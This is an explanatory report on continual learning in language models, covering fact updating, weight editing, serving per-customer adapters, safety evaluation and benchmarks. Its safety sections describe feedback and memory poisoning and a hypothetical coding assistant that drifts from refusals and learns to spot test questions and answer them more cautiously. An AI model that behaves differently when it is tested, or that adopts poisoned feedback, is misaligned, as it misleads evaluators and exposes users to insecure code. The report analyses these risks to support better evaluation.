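User reactions can improve a model's behavior, but they seldom contain information about events after its knowledge cutoff. To add that information, a developer has to train the model on newer documents, and a model learns surprisingly little from training on a document once. In the SEAL experiments, for example, training a model on just the text of a passage barely improved its answers about that passage.

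### Why one sentence teaches so little

Suppose a training document contains the sentence "Harlow's finance director is Dana Reyes". Training on it makes the model more likely to produce "Dana Reyes" after "Harlow's finance director is". The model may still fail to answer "Who runs the money side at Harlow?", because it was trained on only one wording.

The opposite direction is harder. Training on the sentence doesn't directly make "Harlow" more likely after "Dana Reyes is the finance director of". A model that learns "A is B" can therefore fail to give A when asked about B, which is known as the reversal curse. If the sentence were in its context, the model could use attention to find it from either name.

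Training a model on new facts also rarely teaches it related ones. Lu et al. (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, fine-tuned a model on entries from a biological vocabulary for 20 passes through the data. The model's answers changed from wrong to right for only 22 (5.8%) of the 379 terms left out of training. The original model already showed some hidden knowledge of most of these 22, so training seems to have brought out half-known facts more than it taught new ones.

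### The same facts in context and in the weights

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of invented facts or placed the same set in its context, then asked questions that required some inference. In a third condition, a model first read the facts in context and wrote out rephrasings and consequences, which the researchers added to the fine-tuning data.

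| Facts | Training examples | Plain fine-tuning | In context | Fine-tuning with added inferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities, asked in reverse | 3,600 | Near 0% | Near 100% | Similar to context |
| Comparisons of nonsense things, asked in reverse | 1,000 | Weakest | Somewhat better | Best |
| Nonsense syllogisms | 69 | Above chance | Much better | Better still |
| An invented hierarchy of animals and objects | 2,200 | Some success on reversals | Moderately better | Often better than context |

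In the celebrity test, the model chose among four names, so guessing would have scored about 25%, but the fine-tuned model scored near zero. In its training set, some celebrities' names always came before their descriptions, while others appeared in both orders. Given a description, the model always chose a name it had seen after a description in training, and the right answer was never one of those. The score therefore reflects this learned bias as well as missing knowledge.

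Reversals were less difficult in the hierarchy, where other facts also helped identify the answer. A model that has read "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" has some basis for linking eagles to birds. But when the training documents gave only a category's parent, all the methods did poorly at inferring the rest, and context helped very little.

The advantage of context also depends on the model. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse in context than with plain fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words made the larger model worse in context. Lampinen and colleagues tested only these two models, both now old, though other groups have found the reversal curse in other models.

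### Synthetic expansion

The third condition is a small-scale example of synthetic expansion, in which a model rewrites a few documents in many ways before training. Lampinen and colleagues prompted the model in two ways. They gave it a single sentence to rewrite, turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips", and they gave it all the documents and asked it to connect one of them to the rest.

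The rewritten text states outright what a reader could have inferred from the original, so training can strengthen those statements directly. It adds no outside information. Lampinen and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model picks out the people and things in a set of documents and writes about the links between them. The amount of text can grow quickly, since a manual that mentions 20 people and things gives the model 190 pairs to write about.

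If one training example contains three rewritten versions of a fact, the model can easily predict the second and third from the first, so it learns little from them. Splitting the versions into separate examples consistently improved results with expanded data.

The main risk is that the rewriting model draws wrong inferences from the source. These then enter the training data stated as confidently as correct ones, perhaps in several wordings. Synthetic expansion suits a stable policy manual better than daily news, because someone has to generate and ideally check the new text before each update.

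### Continued pretraining on newer web pages

Continued pretraining can update a model's general knowledge with less compute than training a new model from scratch. Developers normally lower the learning rate toward zero by the end of pretraining, so a finished model would hardly change if training continued at that rate. They therefore raise the rate again for the new text, then lower it once more. If they raise it too far, training on the new text erases too much of what the model learned earlier.

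Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested this over a simulated decade in *TiC-LM*. They divided Common Crawl, the public web archive, into 114 monthly collections from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then updated it on the other 113 months one at a time, using about 2.9 billion training tokens for each update. The best peak learning rate for the monthly updates was a thirtieth of the peak rate in the initial training.

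Many runs also used replay. If a month's training has B tokens and a share α comes from the new month t, each earlier month supplies

(1 − α)B / (t − 1)

When half of each update is new data (α = ½), the last update uses about 1.5 billion new tokens and 13 million from each earlier month. Li and colleagues also tried α = 1/t, which draws equally from all months, so by the end less than 1% of each update is new.

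The table compares these models with seven others that the researchers trained from scratch, about one every two years. Each figure is the logarithm of perplexity minus that of a model trained from scratch on all 114 months. Lower is better, and 0.082 means a perplexity about 8.5% higher than that model's.

| Test text | No replay | Half replay | All months equal | From scratch every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
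| Web pages from earlier months | 0.082 | 0.007 | 0.001 | −0.003 |
| Web pages from the newest month | −0.011 | 0.007 | 0.044 | 0.037 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |
| Stack Overflow answers | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| Answers to math questions | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |

The last four rows are for text from the same period as each model's newest training data. Replaying half the data nearly eliminated forgetting of older web pages but slightly worsened results on new ones. Also lowering the peak learning rate from month to month brought the score on older pages to −0.002. With EWC, which protects important weights, that score was still 0.055.

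Replaying old web pages hurt performance on subjects that change quickly. PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, came out in 2016, so the earliest pages contain nothing about it and replaying them wastes training. Replay helped with NumPy, an older library for numerical work, because it appears most in the early pages. No single mix of old and new pages suited both libraries. A coding agent might need less replay than a model for general use.

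Li and colleagues report that the updated models nearly matched the series of retrained ones on general web text with 2.6 times less computing. That figure compares the 1.16 trillion tokens used to train all seven retrained models with the 440 billion used for one updated model. The last retrained model used only 220 billion tokens, and when the updated model was limited to the same number, it did worse on both old and new web pages. Updating therefore saves computing for a developer who needs a current model every month, but someone who needs only one current model would do better to train it from scratch.

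The study mostly measured how well models predict text, because its accuracy tests were too noisy at this scale. A model can get better at predicting text by learning new formatting and vocabulary as well as new facts. On changed facts in Wikipedia, models often scored best after training on web data from years after the matching month, even without replay. Other pages probably repeat a fact in the meantime, which again suggests a model needs to see it many times.

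### Editing chosen weights

Instead of training on documents, a developer can try to change one fact directly. The best-known method, ROME, dates from 2022 and treats one feedforward layer in the middle of the network as a memory that links keys to values, much like the fast weights described earlier. To change the payment terms of the supplier Harrow, ROME first finds the key k that the layer receives when the model reads "Harrow". It then searches for a value v that would make the rest of the network give the new answer. Finally it changes the layer's matrix W:

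W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C measures how strongly keys from ordinary text point in each direction. Like the delta rule, the formula corrects the layer's output for this key, but it makes most of the change in directions where ordinary keys rarely point.

In the earlier example, storing Harrow's 60 days with the delta rule changed the answer for Harlow from 30 to 58.8. Suppose ordinary keys mostly use their first number, so that C has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With the same keys, ROME changes W from (30, 0) to about (30.8, 59.0), which returns 60 for Harrow and 30.8 for Harlow. A follow-up method, MEMIT, makes thousands of edits at once and spreads them over several layers.

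Even a perfect edit changes only what the model retrieves when a question names Harrow. If someone asks which supplier allows 60 days, the model starts from "60 days", which has a different key, so the edit doesn't apply. The weights may also separately store a conclusion drawn from the old terms, such as "pay Harrow first", which editing the payment terms doesn't remove. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues tested such consequences, which they called ripple effects, and found that editing methods often failed on them. Stating the new fact in the context worked better.

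According to *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), these tests check only facts that researchers have already identified as related to the edit, so they miss damage to anything else the model knows. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) looked for differences between the original and edited models without a fixed list of what to check. A knowledge edit changed scores on standard personality tests by only about 0.015, but comparing the models' written answers to one set of questions confirmed an average of 41 differences. The side effects included advertising, occasional hate speech and more willingness to use deception. Adding an isolated fact to the agent's notes is usually safer than editing the weights.

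### Wrong answers about old facts

Ordinary fine-tuning on new facts can also damage a model's knowledge of old ones. In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones and then hallucinate more. *InstructReplay* (2026) cites this result in its review of the field. In this work, "hallucinate" means to give a wrong answer to a question that the model previously answered correctly.

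Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment and looked for the cause. They sorted simple questions, such as what a state's capital is, into those Qwen 2.5 1.5B always answered correctly and those it never did. Then they trained it on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy on those reached 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell about 15 points as it learned the new facts.

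| Training | New facts learned | Known facts still answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Known and new facts, all weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and new facts, feedforward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Known and new facts, attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Training only the attention layers protects old knowledge by preventing the model from learning new facts, which is useful when a developer wants to teach only a format or a tone. To add facts while protecting old ones, Kaplan and colleagues used a form of self-distillation. They saved a copy of the model after one round of training on known facts, then penalized the new model for moving away from the copy's predictions on the training examples. The new model learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty and still answered 91% of the known ones correctly, compared with 78% to 84% under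 EWC, LoRA and other methods that limit changes to the weights.

The team considered three explanations. The model might have run out of room, or learned to answer confidently whether or not it knew, or the new facts might have interfered with similar old ones. To tell these apart, they trained models on facts about invented places, some with names that sounded like cities, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes for names. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece caused mistakes about real cities like Milan, while learning a million facts about random codes caused almost no forgetting.

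This is strong evidence for interference. If the damage came from new facts taking up room or encouraging confident answers, it should not depend on what the places are called. The result also matches the Harlow and Harrow arithmetic, in which the damage grows with the overlap between keys. Unfortunately, most new facts that a developer wants to add concern people, companies and products with ordinary names.

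The problem is smaller in more typical training. On 15,000 general instructions, standard fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak, but only 2.6 points from its level before fine-tuning. Self-distillation lowered it by 1.7 points from its peak. Continued pretraining may differ again, because the model trains on varied text instead of repeated short questions and answers. For single facts, search remains the usual remedy, and *InstructReplay* cites a 2024 study in which retrieval beat fine-tuning on raw text.

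### New facts that change behavior

Fine-tuning a model on a set of facts can change how it behaves on unrelated subjects. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on outdated names for birds. The models then behaved as if they were in the 19th century in other ways too. This makes sense because the old names appear mostly in old books in the pretraining data. One way to make the names more probable is to make the whole style and outlook of those books more probable.

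*Behavioral Couplings* reports a delayed version of the problem in its new experiments. Training on documents can link two behaviors without making either one appear, and later fine-tuning on one then brings out the other. Suppose a batch of business articles describes companies that pay suppliers quickly and also skip approval checks. A model trained on the articles might pass every test, but if the developer later rewarded it for paying quickly, it might start skipping the checks too.

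A developer who tests only right after adding documents would miss this. The deployment training loop has the same weakness, because its tests come after each update and can't cover every later update. The study shows that such links can form, but not that they are common in ordinary updates.

### Releases on the coarse time scale

A new release combines several of these methods. It may come from a new pretraining run, from continued pretraining or only from further training in skills. Outsiders usually see just a new name, some test scores and a stated cutoff. Anthropic's stated cutoffs have advanced unevenly. Opus 5 moved the newest cutoff forward by four months in July 2026, and Opus 5.5 moved it by one month in September. Haiku 5.5 in October and Fable 5.2 in November kept the cutoff of Opus 5.5, just as Opus 4.8 had kept that of Opus 4.7. Any improvement in these models over others with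 the same cutoff had to come from something other than newer knowledge, such as more training in skills or a different model size. Customers upgrading from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 still got newer knowledge, because the smaller models follow their own schedule.

Models therefore gain skills and knowledge at different rates. A developer can improve a model's coding through reinforcement learning on tasks with tests, and the tasks needn't involve anything recent. New knowledge requires enough new text for each fact to appear repeatedly. That text takes time to accumulate, so there would be a delay even if training took no time.

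### Doubao-Seed-Evolving

ByteDance offers a model called Doubao-Seed-Evolving, whose name suggests something closer to continual learning. Xinyue (2026), in *Seedance 2.5将于7月上线,服务具身智能、工业制造等产业场景*, a report on the company's June 23 cloud conference for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, says the model went online for coding and agent work, with two to four updates planned each month. The model may be slightly older, since Yang (2026), in *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*, says ByteDance updated it that day alongside the release of its Seed2.1 models.

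At that rate, customers get a new version every one to two weeks under the same name. It isn't clear from the name how ByteDance makes each version. The company could be training on customers' logs, as Cursor does, or releasing ordinary new versions more often than other developers.

ByteDance's own pages on Seed2.1 don't settle this. The product page, ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1*, lists only a Pro and a Turbo model, and the longer announcement, ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026), doesn't mention Seed-Evolving either. According to the announcement, feedback from users and developers guided work on Seed2.1, and the company adjusted the models against real cases. But a team can use feedback without putting any customer's logs into the training data, for example by reading complaints about spreadsheets and building new training tasks to address them.

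The announcement also describes a program called "Seed for Seed", in which Seed2.1 helps to develop ByteDance's models. It writes fine-tuning examples, diagnoses weaknesses and improves the reinforcement learning software, in jobs that can last from hours to dozens of days. This could speed up releases without any learning from deployment. ByteDance has plenty of usage it could learn from, since its Doubao models were processing over 180 trillion tokens a day by June, but that volume is not evidence that the company trains on it. The published evidence shows that Seed-Evolving is updated frequently, but not whether it learns from its users.

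## Obstacles to serving a model that keeps changing

A developer that updates its model every few hours, as Cursor does, can still serve all its customers with the same weights. But pooled training can't teach the model one company's rule about second signatures, because the rule would be wrong for most other companies. Training that rule into the model would require separate weights for that company, which are much more expensive to serve.

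### The cost of separate weights

For each new token, a server must read the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the calculations. Servers therefore process many users' requests in one batch, reading the weights once for all of them. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026) report in *InfiniLoRA* that a graphics processor needs tens to hundreds of requests in a batch to generate text efficiently. If each customer has their own full copy of the model, requests from different customers can't share a batch.

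Adapters restore most of the sharing. With shared weights W and a customer's adapter BA, the output for an input x is

(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)

The server calculates Wx for the whole batch at once, then does the much smaller calculation B(Ax) for each customer and adds the result. By Chen and colleagues' figures, Llama 3 70B takes up 140 GB and an adapter of width 64 takes up 1.05 GB. To generate one token for each of 100 customers, the server reads 140 + 105 = 245 GB with adapters, compared with 14,000 GB if each customer has a full copy of the model.

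The same figures give the storage for 10,000 customers.

| Model | One full copy | One adapter | 10,000 full copies | One model and 10,000 adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 16 GB | 0.21 GB | 160 TB | 2.1 TB |
| Llama 3 70B | 140 GB | 1.05 GB | 1,400 TB | 10.6 TB |
| Qwen3 30B | 60 GB | 6.18 GB | 600 TB | 61.9 TB |

The adapter for Qwen3 30B is about six times as large as the one for Llama 3 70B, although the model itself is less than half the size. Qwen3 30B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains 128 alternative blocks, and the adapter has to add weights to every block. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that an adapter is usually about 1% of the model's size, but the one for Qwen3 30B is 10%.

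Even 10.6 TB doesn't fit on a graphics processor. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) keeps all the adapters in the server's ordinary memory and copies to the processor only those that the current batch needs. While one batch runs, it predicts which adapters the next batch will use and starts loading them. On one processor running a 7-billion-weight Llama model, it handled 8.05 requests a second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. Running a separate full copy of the model for each customer handled 2.04 requests a second with 5 customers and ran out of memory with 100.

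Those adapters had a width of only 8. Chen and colleagues tested 256 adapters of 1.69 GB each. When only a small share of them fit on the processors, the slowest 5% of requests waited hundreds of seconds or more to start. Moving the adapters to a separate server let the system handle about three times as many requests within its time limits.

Smaller adapters are another option. In a type called VeRA, all customers share two fixed random matrices, and each customer's training adjusts only two short lists of numbers per layer. In *Scute*, Walker and Baraniuk (2026) served 64 to 1,024 customers on one processor with VeRA and a similar type of adapter. The processor handled 1.5 to at least 2.5 times as many requests per second as it did with the same adapters converted to LoRA. But an adapter with fewer trainable numbers can learn less. An adapter of any type also works only with the model it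 was trained on, so each new release would probably require 10,000 new training runs.

Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) nevertheless predicts thousands and eventually millions of specialized models, each improving within a narrow field. Baseten sells the infrastructure for running such models, and the essay contains no measurements. It acknowledges a harder case, in which an employee hears an instruction once and has to follow it from then on. The manager's rule about second signatures is such an instruction. An adapter would have only one example to learn the rule from, while a written note would work in the next session.

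### Lessons that reach the wrong customer

Pooled training avoids most of these problems, but it mixes what the model learns from different customers. Suppose the accounts agent works for a company that has negotiated a confidential 12% discount with Harlow. If the developer trains on those sessions, the agent might suggest 12% when a competitor asks what discount to request. Models seldom learn a fact from a single sentence, which gives some protection, but weekly invoices would repeat the discount in the logs.

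If the discount is in a note, someone can delete the note. But nobody knows how to reliably remove a learned pattern from the weights, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). The developer could return to a version from before the model learned from the customer's data and repeat every later update without that data. But the logs for those later updates would come from models that had already learned the discount, so some of the logs might mention it.

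Removing what was learned from logs is much easier with a separate adapter, because the developer can delete the whole file. Separate adapters are more expensive, but they are also more private, provided the developer doesn't train the shared weights on the same logs.

Information can also leak between customers when the model learns nothing. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes systems that save memory by reusing the KV cache from one user's prompt for a similar prompt from another user, and warns that this creates critical privacy and security weaknesses. For example, an unusually fast reply might reveal that someone else had recently sent nearly the same text.

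### People who steer the learning

Some people will try to influence what a model learns from them. In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and let it learn from the people who wrote to it. Users sent it racist and abusive messages, it began posting similar ones, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. Learning didn't cause all of these posts, because some only repeated text that users had told Tay to repeat.

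Pooling feedback from many users makes a single attacker less powerful, but it helps less on topics that few users ask about. Suppose 40 users of a coding agent work with an obscure library in one week, and an attacker opens 100 accounts that all approve of an insecure way to use it. Those accounts are a tiny share of the agent's traffic but 71% of its feedback about that library. If the developer trains on this feedback, the agent may give the insecure code to everyone who uses the library.

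Companies that offer fine-tuning can screen a customer's whole dataset before training. The forum essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an attacker could instead feed harmful material to a continually learning agent one piece at a time, which would be much harder to detect. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, give the example of chemistry tutoring requests that each look harmless but gradually change what the model refuses. Neither work tests such an attack. In a small survey described in *Perspectives on continual learning*, one of the few points on which all respondents agreed was that continual learning would give attackers more opportunities to fine-tune a model for harmful purposes.

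Stored notes are open to the same kind of attack. If an agent reads a deliberately misleading web page and saves its advice as a lesson, the lesson can influence later sessions even after the page is gone. In the *MemDoctor* experiments, a wrong value planted in an agent's memory did far less damage when other records supported the right answer. The researchers wrote directly to the memory, which most attackers can't do, but the result suggests that independent records are a useful defense.

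### Safety evaluations that expire

Developers and government institutes test models for dangerous abilities before release. The Oxford essay argues that these tests assume the model won't change afterward. If a model keeps learning in use, the test results gradually stop describing the model people are using. New learning can also overwrite the model's training to refuse harmful requests, because that training is stored in the same weights as everything else.

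The essay illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, some users object to its refusals, and most of them are honest security staff or annoyed programmers. If the updates reward user satisfaction, CodeBot learns to give way when somebody objects. Months later it refuses much less often, although nobody attacked it. CodeBot might also learn about software exploits from legitimate researchers, or learn to recognize test-like questions and answer those more cautiously. Constant testing could make the last problem worse, because CodeBot would also learn from the tests.

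CodeBot is hypothetical, but real training has had similar side effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" personality also made it mention goblins more often. This change was harmless, but few evaluators would have thought to test for it.

One objection to the Oxford essay is that deployed systems already change. Pacchiardi and colleagues count a growing context and stored notes as continual learning, alongside changes to the weights. An agent with a year of notes may behave very differently from the one evaluators tested, even with identical weights. The essay sets memory aside because a harmful document can be deleted. Deletion makes a bad memory easier to repair, but it doesn't help evaluators, who test the model before the notes exist. They could invent a set of notes, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes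 imitating months of connected events as much harder.

The objection therefore extends the argument to systems in use today. It also shows that an evaluation of the weights keeps some value after the agent saves notes, since an operator can delete them and get back the model the evaluators tested.

### Gates, samples and rollbacks

Developers can also keep the weights fixed between tests, as Jackson and colleagues do with Composer. The Oxford essay accepts that an evaluation then remains valid until the next update. But Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves time only for fairly quick tests, not for experts to question a model with increasingly sophisticated requests, as they must to find out whether it could help someone develop a biological weapon. Tests also can't catch a change they don't measure, as OpenAI found with the sycophantic GPT-4o.

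Small changes can each pass a gate and still add up. Suppose a model refuses 90% of 1,000 harmful test requests. A difference of less than about 2.6 points between two versions could be due to chance, so a gate that compares each version with the previous one will usually pass an update that lowers the true refusal rate by 0.1 points. After 100 such updates, or about three weeks at Cursor's fastest pace, the rate will have fallen to 80%.

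Comparing each version with the fully evaluated one would reveal this decline. The Oxford essay proposes "drift bounds" that would automatically trigger a new evaluation if the model moves too far from its tested state. One possible measure of that distance is the KL divergence between the two versions' outputs. But an average over ordinary prompts could hide a large change on a few dangerous ones.

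Separate weights for each customer make testing even harder. If 10 of 10,000 adapters have become unsafe, a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including any. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the developer would have to test about 2,600.

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test a system after every update if it changes often and differently for each user. They propose running copies of it through long simulated histories before release, pausing to measure how its behavior has changed. Developers would use these measurements to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed system's behavior will change. They acknowledge that this could fail if tiny differences in experience lead to very different behavior. The system might also settle into a pattern of behavior that none of the simulated histories reached. They present no test of the method, so it is too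 early to judge how serious these problems are.

Someone has to notice a bad update before the developer can reverse it, and that could take months if the model's refusal rate falls slowly. The developer can then restore an earlier version if it has saved one, but the model loses everything useful it has learned since. Restoring it also doesn't undo actions the model has already taken as an agent, such as paying the wrong supplier. The model may relearn the bad behavior if the logs it learned from are still in the training data.

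These problems are smaller when lessons are stored as text, because a person can read them and remove one without losing the rest. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* recommends that developers store as much as possible as text, although it expects that some memories will be more efficient in the weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest limiting how much experience a system can learn from between checks, and pausing its learning automatically when its behavior becomes hard to predict. A tighter limit would make the system safer but slower to learn.

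### Rules written for finished models

Changing models are also difficult to regulate. The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that parts of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. That amount becomes a poorer guide to a model's abilities if the model can gain new ones while in use.

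Responsibility for harm also becomes less clear. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, a software company adapts it for insurance, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually makes it discriminate again. The agent caused the change but is the least able to detect it. Regulators could monitor each customer's version continuously, though he warns that this would raise privacy concerns.

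The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI models describes evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle". This extends testing beyond the release date, but it doesn't by itself settle whether a model updated every five hours needs a new evaluation each time. The chapter applies to providers of models that pose systemic risks, not to providers of AI systems, so it doesn't cover a company that only adds a memory store to someone else's model.

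Many developers also have their own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organization METR, reports that these policies commit developers to test whether their models are approaching dangerous levels of capability. If a model learns in use, a developer can keep that commitment only if something prompts new tests after the model changes.

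## Tests of whether systems improve with experience

Safety tests check for harmful changes in a system that learns. Users also need to know whether the learning improves the system, and a single test score can't show that.

### Why a high score is not evidence of learning

Suppose two agents do the same accounting work. The first completes 75% of its tasks in both January and June, while the second goes from 30% to 70%. The first still scores higher in June, although only the second has improved. That improvement may not come from experience, because the June tasks could be easier or the developer could have released a better model in between.

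Most benchmarks can't detect learning, because the tester clears the agent's state between tasks. Keeping the state and giving the tasks in sequence isn't enough. In the talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) gives the example of questions from the AIME, a mathematics competition. Solving one question needn't help with the next, so a good learner might show no improvement. Asawa argues that the tasks must be ones that ordinary training can't prepare a model for, and that they must have something in common that earlier tasks reveal. The agent also needs some sign of how well it is doing. *StreamBench* (2024) attempted to measure improvement over a stream of tasks with feedback.

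### Gain, transfer and retention

Gain is the score with accumulated state minus the score on the same task with the state reset. The tester runs the same system twice, so task difficulty and the model's original ability affect both scores equally.

Suppose the accounts agent learns to handle invoices, then expense claims, then payroll. The tester scores it on all three jobs before it starts and again after it learns each one. These scores are invented.

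| Tested | Invoices | Expenses | Payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any experience | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| After invoices | 70 | 45 | 25 |
| After expenses | 65 | 75 | 40 |
| After payroll | 60 | 70 | 80 |

For the finished agent, average gain is the bottom row minus the top row:

gain = [(60 − 40) + (70 − 30) + (80 − 20)] / 3 = 40

Forward transfer is the help that earlier jobs give on a job the agent hasn't practiced yet. It compares the score just before practice with the score at the start:

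forward transfer = [(45 − 30) + (40 − 20)] / 2 = 17.5

Retention, which researchers usually call backward transfer, compares the final score on each earlier job with the score just after the agent practiced it:

retention = [(60 − 70) + (70 − 75)] / 2 = −7.5

A negative result means the agent has forgotten some of what it learned. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a comparison of eight learning methods, uses these definitions of transfer and retention.

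Each of the three numbers is incomplete on its own. The agent gained 40 points while forgetting part of two jobs. A frozen model without notes has a perfect retention score of zero because it has learned nothing to forget. An agent that scored 75 on every job from start to finish would have a gain of zero, but its final average would be higher than this agent's 70.

High retention isn't always desirable. If the payroll rules change, an agent should stop giving the old answers, but a test that still uses those answers would count this as forgetting. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) mathematically analyzes a related problem, in which the best compromise between all the tasks so far changes as new ones arrive, so a learner that keeps the old compromise performs worse than it could.

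### The Continual Learning Exam

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) contains 120 tasks that more than 50 professionals wrote from their own work. Each task is a ladder of five assignments in one job. In one ladder, an engineer's company uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent first lists which later fixes affect the company's chips. It then uses that list to explain errors in a counter, adapts a fix to the old design, prepares the security approval, and writes notices for customers who already bought the chips.

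The researchers tested 17 combinations of eleven models and four harnesses. The weights were frozen, but each harness could carry memories and skills from one ladder to the next. In one run, the agent could submit only once per level and received no diagnostic feedback. In the other, an agent that failed was told which broad category of requirements it had missed and could submit once more.

| Harness and model | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, feedback and a second submission | Whole ladders in the second run |
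|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 42.17% | 47.67% | 28 of 120 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 27.00% | 40.17% | 23 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.83% | 33.17% | 21 |
| Hermes-Agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.33% | 33.67% | 19 |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18.67% | 24.00% | 7 |
| Hermes-Agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.83% | 27.33% | 16 |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.33% | 10.00% | 4 |

The median rise between the two runs was 5.33 points. The second run added both feedback and another attempt, so the rise is not a measure of learning. An agent with a 40% chance of passing a level would pass 64% of the time with two independent attempts, even if it learned nothing from the feedback.

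The completion rates understate how often a model passes the levels it attempts, because a failed level ends the ladder and all later levels count as failed. With one submission, Opus 5 passed 253 of the 600 levels but reached only 349, so it passed 72% of the levels it attempted.

Success rates seem to rise along the ladder. In the median configuration, agents succeeded in 50% of their attempts at the second level and 75% at the fifth. This rise could come from learning or from selection. Suppose that half of the ladders are easy, with a 90% chance of passing each level, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. An agent that learns nothing passes 60% of first levels. Three quarters of the ladders that continue are easy, so it passes 75% of the second levels it reaches, and then 84% of the third. The paper makes the same point about its own figures, and adds that agents carry forward experience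 from the levels they have passed.

Two other features could hide learning. A submission passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, and the average checklist grows from 19 items at the first level to 37 at the fifth. An agent that gets each item right 98% of the time would pass 68% of the shorter lists and 47% of the longer ones. The all-or-nothing rule also makes grading errors matter more. The AI agent that grades the work disagreed with human graders on 23 of 732 items. At that rate, a typical list of 27 items would contain nearly one wrong mark on average. A single wrong mark would fail a perfect submission, though most wouldn't change the verdict on a submission with several real faults.

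The harness makes a large difference. With the same six models, Hermes-Agent averaged 28.17% in the second run and OpenClaw averaged 16.75%. Hermes-Agent might have better memory, or it might be better at running tools and managing long tasks. Newer models did not always do better. With Hermes-Agent and one submission, Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 21.00% of levels, 3.7 Flash passed 25.33%, and 3.8 Flash passed 21.17%.

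To measure how much the agents' memories contributed, the researchers would need to repeat the exam with the harness reset before each ladder and everything else unchanged. They describe this comparison but did not run it. The comparison would still miss learning within a ladder. Files and application records also carry over between levels, so an agent can reuse its earlier list of fixes by opening the file, without remembering anything. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), a test for agents that act in simulated environments, has a similar control, in which agents attempt 100 advanced tasks either directly or after practicing two related basic tasks for each one.

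### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests every system with and without its accumulated state. Each of its six tasks contains a sequence of problems with a hidden pattern. In one, an agent plays 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed habits, some of whom return later. In another, it forecasts furniture sales for stores in three cities but sees data from only one store each year.

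The database task shows how the measure works. An agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, with up to 15 exploratory queries for each. A correct answer earns

reward = 1 − (queries used / 15)

and a wrong one earns zero. By the eighth question, an agent that has kept its discoveries may know which table holds electronics reviews and which column marks verified purchases. It needs one query and earns 0.93. If the same agent with no memory needs three, it earns 0.80, and the gain is 0.13.

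After question 20, the researchers add a column of updated electronics prices to the database but leave the old column in place. An agent that relies on its memory gets an outdated price and no error message, the same kind of silent failure that Xu and colleagues found with renamed calendar fields.

To combine the six tasks, the researchers divide gain by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (score with state − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

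The hypothetical accounts agent averaged 30 before any experience and 70 at the end, so its normalized gain would be 40/70, or 57%. The researchers measure every system's reward against the same baseline, GPT-5.4 without memory, so a reward of zero means matching that model and a negative reward means doing worse.

| System | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
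| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
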